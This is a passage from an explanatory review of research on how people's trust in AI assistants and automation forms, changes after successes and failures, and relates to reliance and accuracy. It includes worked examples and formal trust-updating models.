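The person in the top row switches 60% of the time and the person in the bottom row 65% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%). A researcher who counted only switches would think they used the AI in almost the same way, but the first gets 54% of the questions right and the second gets 77%. The person who always follows the AI scores between the two.

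Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this difference. They favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which means a high r1 and a low r2 in the formula. They argue that trust ratings cannot show whether someone has this ability. A single rating of an assistant does not indicate which of its answers the person will believe.

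If Ruth becomes more trusting without getting better at spotting errors, r1 and r2 should both rise. Under the formula, if both rise by 10 percentage points, her accuracy changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points. She gains 4 points if a is 70%, gains nothing if it is 50%, and loses 4 points if it is 30%.

The value of a depends on the person as well as the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. A user who is right 60% of the time will disagree with it on 44 of 100 questions. The assistant will be right on 32 of these, so a is 73%. A user who is right 95% of the time will disagree with it on 23, and the assistant will be right on only four, so a is 17% and more trust would reduce their accuracy.

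*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, when shown written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The experienced group was better at telling good advice from bad, but it also turned down more good advice. Suppose both groups switched at these rates on yes-or-no questions where they first disagreed with the AI. If the AI was right on 70% of those questions, the inexperienced group would get 62% right and the experienced group 55%. If the AI was right on only 50%, the inexperienced group would get 52% right and the experienced group 57%.

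### Handing over whole tasks

In the simple case, the automation is good and more use goes with better results, as Ranes and colleagues found with aviators. Each 10% increase in the time aviators left the automation on went with a task score 1.06 points higher. The true benefit may be larger, because the software prompted aviators to switch on the automation when they were doing badly, which should have made heavy users look worse. The aviators did not report a lighter workload, though.

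When an AI agent does most of a project, the person may not be able to judge the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a task the company had used to test data science job applicants. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6), and they thought aloud as they worked.

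The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute measure of leaving. By default, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to make predictions. For instance, it might label people with few meetings as likely to leave and then "predict" leaving from the number of meetings. The resulting model predicts the substitute measure with over 90% accuracy but does not predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 submitted one with this fault without noticing it.

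Participants who delegated more finished more of the task. The nine who pasted the instructions straight into the agent completed 82% of the required parts on average, while the five who first explored the data and broke the problem into steps completed 18%. Those who stayed more involved understood their work much better. One designer completed every part with two prompts but could not explain how the model worked.

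Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference was small and so were the groups: the nine people who pasted the instructions scored 51% for validity, and the five who explored scored 65%. Also, someone who runs out of time before training a model cannot train a faulty one. A safer conclusion is that delegation produced finished work faster than people could check it. Newer agents may avoid this particular fault, but a person who cannot explain the model would not know whether the agent had avoided it.

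Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI more with data science felt more confident in their results (a correlation of .68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants' accounts of how they delegate did not match well with what they did. Seven of the 12 participants with less expertise were less involved in the session than they had said they usually are, and none were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of that gap.

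### Experiments that change trust

These correlations don't show whether trust affects reliance or later performance. To find out, researchers have to change people's trust in the tool, which is hard to do without also changing something else.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tried to change people's trust in an AI assistant by changing its manner. They asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts recommended. The assistant then argued against the experts. It gave everyone the same arguments, but it was warm to some people, with praise and emojis, and for some it explained its points through their job or hobbies.

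In every version, most people who had first approved the money changed their minds. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither warmth nor personal framing detectably changed how many people followed it, and neither had an indirect effect through trust. Following the assistant could therefore have led people to trust it, rather than the reverse, since they rated their trust after deciding. The experiment cannot show whether following the assistant was wise, because the question had no right answer.

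A second approach is to change what people expect. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In two of three rounds, the researchers pretended that AI was improving the mouse's movements. Students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy and reported effort did not detectably change. Earlier experiments with sham AI gave mixed results, including some faster reactions. The loop would not produce an improvement here, because there was no AI help to rely on.

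Driving simulators provide a better test, since the automation works until it fails. In one experiment, 40 people read introductions that either promoted or lowered trust in a self-driving car, then rode in it while doing another task. Those who read the trust-promoting introduction watched the road less. When an emergency required them to take over, they took more than a second longer on average than the other group, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. This is the most direct evidence that raising trust can harm later performance, and it fits Patton's finding that people who trust more look less. But a cautious introduction also tells people what the car can't do, so the two groups may have differed in knowledge as well as in trust.

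An assistant's track record can have a similar effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with others. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the perfect record 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the two were about equally persuasive.

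In the first of these experiments, the assistant with the perfect record also argued for a wrong answer in some of the fifth conversations, and it still persuaded students. Its record raised both r1 and r2. That would benefit students on balance if the assistant stayed accurate, but these students had no warning that its accuracy would change.

### The case for trust as a lever

Some researchers still see trust as a way to improve people's use of AI, despite the low correlations. Patton argues that trust matters even where it does not change reliance, because a person who has to rely on a system they distrust will feel more stress and may neglect other work to watch it. In Ma and colleagues' study, the participant who trusted AI least, a designer, needed the agent for a task she could not do herself. She completed 63% of it and reported very low confidence and a high mental load.

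In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants each made 30 decisions with a simulated AI. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After each decision, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

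Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95. These figures aren't comparable with Patton's .15, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation among individual decisions. They also pooled everyone's decisions, so the figures combine differences in trust between people with changes in each person's trust from one decision to the next. The doctors' error rates are more informative because they show how much behaviour differed.

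Srinivasan and Thomason then used the trust ratings to decide when the AI should give extra help. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI explained why its answer might be right. This reduced the rejection of right advice by 13% to 31% and improved decisions made at those trust levels by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI explained why its answer might be wrong, which reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved decisions by 8% to 20%. Always giving the explanations generally worked less well. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also helped when their trust was high.

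These measures changed what people saw, or how long they thought, at moments when their trust made a particular mistake likely. They did not have to change the trust itself. In the formula, the aim was to raise r1 when it was too low and lower r2 when it was too high, which a general increase or decrease in trust cannot do. The method requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate this accurately enough from behaviour alone, so for now the assistant would have to keep asking users.

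## How trust moves after a single success or failure

Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a new trust rating after every decision. With frequent ratings, researchers can measure how far one good or bad result moves trust, which they can't do with only a rating before and after a twenty-minute session. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, collected frequent ratings from 75 people doing a memory test. Each person looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. After their first choice, an automated aid suggested left or right. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because there were only two options, they could work out whether the aid had been right.

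Yang and colleagues describe three regularities in how trust changes, drawing partly on their other work. A person's trust rating after one task is close to their rating after the previous task. Failures lower trust by more than successes raise it, a pattern called negativity bias. The changes shrink as a person gains experience with the same tool, until trust more or less settles.

The memory test gives the clearest numbers for the second regularity:

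| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. Lee and Moray had seen the same imbalance in their simulated pasteurisation plant, where trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply the two times it failed. Failures were rare in that experiment, which might be the only reason they had a large effect. In the memory test, however, the worst aid failed on 12 of the 40 trials, and failures still had the larger effect.

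Trust can still rise overall if successes outnumber failures by enough. Some people had an aid that was right 80% of the time, so they saw four successes for every failure, and four gains of about 1.6 points outweigh one loss of about 4.3. At 70%, seven successes add about 11 points and three failures subtract about 13, so trust should slip slightly. The final ratings fit this arithmetic fairly well, averaging 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

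### Whether the negativity bias is a bias

People can react more to failures than to successes without making a mistake, although the word "bias" suggests otherwise. Suppose Ruth keeps an exact tally of her coding assistant's suggestions and sets her trust equal to its success rate. After eight good suggestions out of ten, her trust is 80%. Another good one would raise it to 9 out of 11, or 81.8%, and a bad one would lower it to 8 out of 11, or 72.7%. The failure would move her trust four times as far because she was expecting a success. After 80 good suggestions out of 100, the next result would move her trust by only +0.2 or −0.8 percentage points. Ruth's exact tally would therefore produce all three regularities.

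If people kept an exact tally of an aid's successes and failures, a failure should change their trust about twice as much as a success when the aid is right 70% of the time, and nine times as much when it is right 90% of the time. People probably don't track results this exactly. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between their reliability groups in how much a single result changed trust, though with only 75 people in three groups, they could have missed one.

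The last row of the table is harder to explain with a tally. When people had chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer, even though the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people forgive an error more easily if it does no damage. People who followed the bad advice may also have trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust had further to fall.

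Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected people's wrong answers, and by 1.2 when they already had the right one. This is quite a sensible way to decide when to follow an aid, although Yang and colleagues count it as irrational too. The decision should depend on how often the aid is right when it disagrees with the user, and people learn more about that when the aid corrects them than when it agrees with them. The investors studied by Maier and colleagues also seemed to compare the AI's results with their own.

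### Pharmacists and pill recognition

Most of the early evidence came from volunteers doing simple tasks. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of the three regularities on 50 licensed US pharmacists. The pharmacists looked at photographs of filled vials and decided whether the pills matched the prescription. They did 100 checks with an AI that gave its verdict first, 100 with an AI that interrupted only when its verdict differed from theirs, and 100 alone. After each assisted check, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

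The AI normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time so that they would have enough failures to study.

A correct verdict moved trust by an average of 3.0 points and an incorrect one by 15.8, about five times as far. If trust had exactly tracked the record of an AI that is right 79% of the time, the ratio would have been just under four. The pharmacists may have reacted more strongly to failures because they expected a nearly perfect tool, so each failure surprised them more. Their reactions to failures also varied widely, from almost no change in trust to a nearly complete loss of it, with a standard deviation of 23.6 points.

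Changes in trust also shrank with experience. Each further failure moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the twentieth would move it by nearly 8 points less than the first. For successes, the change shrank by about 0.04 points each time.

Trust changed by an average of 15.4 points when the AI interrupted, compared with 5.9 when it gave its verdict first and 2.6 when it silently agreed. Kim and colleagues suggest that interruptions have an especially strong effect on trust. But the AI interrupted when it disagreed with the pharmacists, who were usually right. As a result, most interruptions were AI errors (81%, compared with about 1% of silent agreements). Most of the gap therefore comes from trust changing more after failures than after successes.

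### How much trust carries over

The pharmacists' trust ratings stayed close to the ones just before them, and two ratings were less closely related when more checks came between them. How strongly trust carries over seems to depend on what other information people have. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, trust carried over less when the AI displayed how uncertain it was about each pill. Pharmacists who saw that display seem to have based their ratings more on the current case and less on earlier ones.

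The wording of the question also matters. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, about 21 fictional patients. The clinicians rated their trust in each AI recommendation on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was correct. An extra point of trust in one recommendation was associated with only 0.27 points more in the next. This carry-over may be weak because clinicians could judge each recommendation on its own evidence, such as whether the diagnosis fit the symptoms.

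The AI was wrong about 11 of the 21 patients, and the clinicians found out each time. Their trust fell by about 0.03 points per patient, or roughly half a point over the whole series, and it fell in only one of the two sets of patients. A strong negativity bias might have caused a much larger drop. The clinicians trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

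Average changes in trust can hide large differences between people. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked drivers' trust in an automated system from one intersection to the next. On average, trust rose at first, fell when the system began to make errors, and rose again once it was reliable, but more slowly than the first time. Some participants, however, trusted the system highly throughout.

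In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, people's trust in a robot fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after a block that contained failures. Because they rated their trust after whole blocks, other things could have affected it in the meantime, such as initial expectations that were too high or growing familiarity with the robot. A single result seems to affect trust most predictably when people notice it and rate their trust straight afterwards.

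### What changes when people see outcomes

The pharmacists and the people in the memory test always learned how each decision turned out, but people often don't in everyday use. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total.

Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages, how they had rated each other and how similar their interests were. They estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. After doing this alone for 12 couples, two of them for practice, they went through the same couples again with an AI's predictions and could revise their answers. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and on average its predictions were better than the participants' own. In a randomly chosen half of the conditions,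 people saw what had happened after each revised answer. Some conditions also included charts that explained the AI's predictions, but these had no reliable effect on how much people followed the AI.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Ahn and colleagues call this measure of reliance "behavioural trust". People who see outcomes can learn that the AI predicts better than they do. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who don't see outcomes tend to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. *The Belief Update Gate* cites the same work to support the point that such shortcuts can lead to too much or too little reliance.

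Ahn and colleagues then looked at how each task affected the next. Sometimes a person's first estimate was better than the AI's, but they made it worse by moving it towards the AI's. Afterwards, people who saw outcomes followed the AI less on the next task, while people who did not see outcomes showed no such change. The two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

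Reacting this way also made them less accurate. After following advice that had hurt them, people with feedback made larger errors on the next task. The AI was still the better predictor on average, so relying on it less after one bad result was usually a mistake. This is close to the full loop, in which a poor result reduces reliance and lower reliance leads to another poor result. Learning the outcome can't explain all of the effect, though, because people without feedback also made somewhat larger errors after being misled, a result that just missed statistical significance.

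Ahn and colleagues also report that, with feedback, reliance increased from each task to the next. Their evidence is a positive coefficient linking the weight of advice on one task to the weight of advice on the next. Like the correlation between the two ratings from Kim and Park's drivers, this coefficient shows persistence rather than an increase. It would still be positive if Ruth's weight of advice fell from 0.8 on one couple to 0.7 on the next, and Tom's fell from 0.3 to 0.2. The comparison between the groups does show that feedback raised reliance overall.

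### Why accuracy gained so little

Feedback raised people's reliance much more than it improved their accuracy. In the first experiment, it reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the second, the reduction was about a third as large and not statistically significant.

Ahn and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to extreme reactions to the advice. Suppose Ruth gives a couple a 50% chance and the AI estimates 70%. Revising her answer to 90% would overshoot the advice, and revising it to 40% would contradict it. Feedback raised the rate of overshooting from 8.48% to 21.34% of answers, and of contradicting from 3.17% to 6.57%. People with feedback ended up with more nearly right answers and more badly wrong ones.

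Contradicting the AI made people's answers worse on average. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, overshooting the AI's advice did harm only when people moved more than about twice the distance from their first answer to the advice. Accuracy kept improving up to that point, so in the example, Ruth's 90% would have been about the best answer.

This odd result comes partly from how Ahn and colleagues measured errors. Each couple either had a second date or didn't, so the right answer was always 0% or 100%. If couples like Ruth's have a second date 70% of the time, an answer of 70% is off by 42 points on average, while an answer of 100% is off by only 30. Exaggerated answers can therefore score better on this measure. Participants' bonuses, however, depended on squared errors, which make 70% the best answer. Ahn and colleagues ran additional checks with squared errors, but based their main explanation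 on the first measure.

There may be little paradox to explain. A 0.3 standard deviation increase in reliance would raise accuracy by the same amount only if nothing else affected accuracy, but whether two strangers want a second date depends on much that neither the person nor the AI can see.

### Early and late errors

If changes in trust shrink with experience, an error should lower trust more when a person has just started using a tool. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Trust Recovery Journey* with 208 people, who evaluated 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI made an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell after the error in both conditions and recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after an early error, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of a later mistake. This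 fits with *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), in which people estimated jail sentences for 20 criminal cases and came to trust an accurate AI more over time.

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two other experiments in which a large early error reduced reliance on an algorithm substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. The timing no longer made a significant difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. After a bad start, people who must accept or reject an algorithm outright may give up on it, whereas those who can take part of its advice can keep testing it at little risk.

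Early failures may also undermine attempts to teach people about an AI's limits. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a debugging exercise in which people critically examined an AI's performance to learn when to rely on it. They relied on the AI less instead, possibly because the exercise showed them its weaknesses so early. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation, also concludes that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance.

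Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators, and showed them 14 images that an AI had classified. For most people, the AI raised one false alarm, which was either severe or minor and came first, last or at a random point. The others saw no errors. Everyone rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5:

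| | Error first | Error at random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image. But people who saw the error first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating their trust, while people who saw it last saw none. The experiment therefore compares trust after people have had time to recover from an error with trust immediately after one.

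Both results could be true of the same people. Suppose Ruth's assistant fails on her second task and her trust drops from 60 to 40. A dozen good results then bring it back up to 65. Tom's assistant works well until his last task, when it fails and his trust drops from 70 to 60. The early error lowered trust more, by 20 points compared with 10. But a researcher who asked them only at the end would find that Tom trusts the assistant less and might conclude that late errors are worse. Kahr and colleagues could separate the drop from the recovery because they followed people through the series.

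The evidence that late errors are worse is also fairly weak. Freel and colleagues list several significant differences between a severe last error and other conditions, all in the military scenario, but a severe first error is not one of those conditions. Average ratings after severe first and severe last errors differ by 0.26. The two groups in the last column of the table differ by 0.14 even though neither saw any errors, which gives a rough idea of how much these averages can vary by chance.

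Some of the disagreement may arise because some studies ask people about trust while others watch what they do. A conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but that the timing made no significant difference to how much weight they gave its advice. The ratings agree with those of Freel and colleagues, but the behaviour supports neither side. For someone who will keep using a tool, the studies that track behaviour after the error are more useful, and they suggest that an early error does more harm than a later one.

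### Which errors move trust most

The consequences of an error seem to affect trust more than the fact that it happened. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, a single minor error left trust about where it was for people who saw no errors, while a severe one lowered it noticeably. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the memory test, too, bad advice lowered trust more when it led to a wrong final answer.

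A pharmacy AI can wrongly reject a correctly filled vial, which wastes time, or wrongly approve an incorrectly filled one, which could harm a patient. Kim and colleagues report that trust fell more after wrong rejections, which would be surprising if consequences matter most, but the labels may have been mixed up, so the comparison is unreliable. When the AI gave its verdict first, the reported drops were about 16 points after wrong rejections and 13 after wrong approvals. The study design should have produced about 800 wrong rejections and 250 wrong approvals in that condition, but the results table lists 76 and 800. In the other pharmacist study, one participant said that wrong rejections had reduced their trust in the AI less because it should serve as "a cautionary tool".

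People may also lose more trust when an AI fails at something easy, because it then seems unlikely to manage anything harder. Earlier experiments found that people thought a system was less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than after errors on difficult ones. However, today's AI systems often fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this also affects people's willingness to use an AI. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the AI on new diagrams, knowing they would earn 50 cents for each success.

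People who had seen errors on easy diagrams offered an average of 23 cents, and people who had seen errors on hard ones offered 25, a difference that was not significant. The easy errors lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than the hard ones did. As in the studies of trust and reliance, people's opinions changed more clearly than their behaviour.

The number of errors had a clear but small effect on what people offered for the AI. Average offers were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the AI to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, it would have been worth up to 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. Offers therefore fell by only 6 cents from one error to five, while this value fell by 20. People who had seen the best AI undervalued it the most, and those who had seen it fail half the time came closest to offering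 what it was worth. Participants had to write their own descriptions, so many may have doubted that they could get good results from any version of the tool.

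## Mathematical models of trust updating

Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant had to keep asking users how much they trusted it. The alternative is to calculate a user's trust from the tool's successes and failures, which requires a formula for how each result changes trust. Researchers can also use such a formula to work out consequences that are easy to miss in a verbal description, such as where trust ends up after hundreds of results.

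### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray published an early formula of this kind in 1992, based on an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. People ran two pumps and a heater for 60 trials over three days. According to Yang and colleagues, the first ten trials were training, and a pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. People rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial.

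Lee and Moray began with a regression that predicted trust from the current trial alone, using the plant's efficiency (its output divided by its input) and whether a fault had occurred. Under that equation, trust returns to normal as soon as the fault is over. They then added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting equation, which looks like this with simpler letters:

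trust now = m × trust last trial + b × performance now + c × performance last trial + d × fault now + e × fault last trial + noise

The letters stand for fixed numbers that the researchers estimate from the ratings. To see how the equation works, take some invented values. Let m be 0.7, let steady performance add 2.4 points per trial, let a fault subtract 2 points on the trial where it happens, and ignore the noise and the last fault term. Trust then stays at 8, because 0.7 × 8 + 2.4 = 8. A single fault has this effect:

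| Trial | Trust |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 |
| Fault | 6.0 |
| 1 later | 6.6 |
| 2 later | 7.0 |
| 3 later | 7.3 |
| 4 later | 7.5 |

The fault lasts one trial, but each new rating starts from 70% of the one before, so trust takes several trials to recover. If e were −1, trust would drop further on the trial after the fault, to 5.6, before it began to rise. Lee also found in the plant experiments that both brief and continuing faults affected trust for several trials.

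Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report that Lee and Moray also tried including trials further back, which did not improve the fit. Older trials could still affect trust, because the previous rating already contains a share of the rating before it, and so on back to the start.

The ratings may depend on performance partly because of how the researchers asked for them. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that the instructions told people they would be assessing "the plant's performance". Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the equation is hard to use elsewhere because it needs a measure of performance and a definition of a fault. A pump has both, but for a chatbot that summarises a contract, someone would have to decide whether leaving out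 a minor clause is a fault.

The equation also does not account for users' experience with the tool. It lowers trust by the same amount for a fault of a given size on trial 40 as on trial 26, but in the memory test and the pharmacy study, trust changed less as people got to know the tool.

### Correcting trust by a fixed share of the error

A simpler rule moves trust part of the way towards each result. Trust runs from 0 to 1, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

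new trust = old trust + k × (outcome − old trust)

The term in brackets is the error in the person's expectation, and k is the fraction of that error they correct. Suppose Ruth's trust in her coding assistant is .80 and k is .1. A success would raise her trust to .82, and a failure would lower it to .72. If the assistant succeeds twice, fails once and succeeds twice more, her trust goes from .80 to .82, .84, .75, .78 and back to .80.

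The rule can also be written as new trust = (1 − k) × old trust + k × outcome, which is a simplified version of Lee and Moray's equation. When trust is above .5, a failure changes trust more than a success does, because the failure is further from what the person expected.

If the assistant is right 80% of the time, Ruth's trust will average .80 in the long run. At that level, four gains of .02 cancel one loss of .08. But her trust will never settle there, because k stays the same no matter how much experience she has. After ten thousand results, a failure would still lower her trust from .80 to .72. If the assistant's reliability is p, her trust has a long-run standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) × k ÷ (2 − k)), or about .09 in this case.

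Trust would settle if k shrank as results accumulated, as it does in the exact tally described earlier. There, the 11th result corrects 1/11 of the error, and the 101st corrects 1/101. A fixed k gives older results progressively less weight. At k = .1, a result from ten tasks ago has about a third of the weight of the latest one.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a formula that does settle. It keeps two running totals, A for good experience and B for bad:

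trust = A ÷ (A + B)

Each success adds s to A, and each failure adds f to B. The starting values of A and B represent what the person believed before using the tool. (The name comes from the Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on A and B. Guo and Yang use its mean as the predicted trust.)

Suppose s is 1 and f is 2, so that a failure counts double. The table compares a new user with one who has since seen 20 successes:

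| | Trust now | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 6, B = 4 | .60 | 7 ÷ 11 = .64 | 6 ÷ 12 = .50 |
| A = 26, B = 4 | .87 | 27 ÷ 31 = .87 | 26 ÷ 32 = .81 |

The failure lowers the new user's trust by .10 and the experienced user's by about .05. The success raises the new user's trust by .04 and the experienced user's by less than .01. The formula reproduces all three patterns from the memory test: trust stays close to its last value, failures change it more than successes do, and changes shrink with experience.

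### Where trust ends up

The formula also implies a level at which trust settles. If the tool is right with probability p, then n tasks bring about pn successes and (1 − p)n failures. The successes add spn to A, and the failures add f(1 − p)n to B. As n grows, these sums swamp the starting values, and n cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction:

long-run trust = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

With p = .8, s = 1 and f = 2, long-run trust is .8 ÷ (.8 + .4), or .67. So a person who always counts failures double will end up with trust of .67 in a tool that is right 80% of the time, and more experience will not close the gap. The gap is small for very good tools. If failures still count double, trust in a tool that is right 99% of the time will end up at .98. If s and f are equal, long-run trust equals p.

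The same thing happens with the error-correction rule if k is .1 for successes and .2 for failures. Trust keeps fluctuating, but its average is again .67.

This follows from the formulas, so it holds for real people only if they keep giving failures extra weight. An exact tally, with s equal to f, also produces larger drops after failures, so those drops do not prove that people weight failures more. The long-run level is better evidence. If failures counted 1.7 times as much as successes, the formula would give 58, 70 and 84 out of 100 for the memory test's three aids, which were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The actual final averages were close to these, at 57, 74 and 82, but people may not have reached their long-run level in 40 trials, and a rating of 74 need not mean that someone expects 74% of the advice to be right.

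Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, estimated the weights of successes (s) and failures (f) for each of 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Across all participants, s averaged 1.64 and f averaged 2.57. But among the 91 people whose trust best fitted the formula, s averaged 2.21 and f averaged 1.88, so successes counted slightly more than failures.

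This group's starting values averaged 232 for A and 128 for B, which gives trust of 64 out of 100. From there, a success would add about 0.2 points and a failure would still subtract more, about 0.3. A hypothetical person with these average values would appear to have a negativity bias, but their trust would eventually reach about 70, slightly above the detector's 66% reliability. The rise would be very slow, from 64 to only 66 after a hundred tasks. An average of many people's estimates may not describe any one of them well, but these figures are a reason to doubt that everyone's trust must end up too low.

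### How well the models predict trust

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on existing data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model started from the estimates for the other 38. It then used that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest.

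Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of .072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .101 for Lee and Moray's model and .139 for a third model, OPTIMo. The comparison was not entirely even, because Guo and Yang had to change the other two models to use only the detector's record of successes and failures. Lee and Moray had designed theirs for a plant with a continuous measure of output and faults of several sizes.

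The model was accurate partly because it regularly received new ratings. Its error fell to .059 when it received a rating every second trial and rose to .085 when it received one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not report how accurate their predictions would have been if they had assumed that trust stays at the person's last rating. Those predictions might have been hard to improve on, because trust changes little from one trial to the next.

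In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, with feedback delayed by a day and longer gaps between ratings. They had 53 people look for soldiers in photographs over five sessions, with two days between sessions. For each of the 30 images in a session, participants made a judgment, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every ten images. The feedback consisted of scores for the person and the AI, explanations of six cases, or only a ranking against other participants.

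Fer and colleagues trained six machine-learning programs to predict trust ratings from ten pieces of information, rather than specifying an updating rule themselves. The best program was a decision tree, which makes predictions by applying a series of tests to the data. It explained 65% of the variation in trust ratings. Adding running totals, such as how often the AI had disagreed with the person so far, raised this to about 70%, with a typical error of 0.65 points.

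Most of that 70% comes from knowing which people trust more than others. The figure fell by 18 percentage points when the researchers removed each person's initial trust rating, and by 9 when they removed the participant's identification number. Removing any other item lowered it by about two points at most, and removing the running total of how the AI's errors compared with the person's own slightly improved the predictions. The identification number can help only if the program already has other ratings from the same person, so the result does not show how well the program would predict a new person's trust.

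Fer and colleagues also left out the first session because trust varied so much during it. That may have made the remaining ratings easier to predict, but the Beta model predicts the largest changes during early experience. Their study therefore shows that people differ in their usual level of trust but provides only weak evidence about how results change that level.

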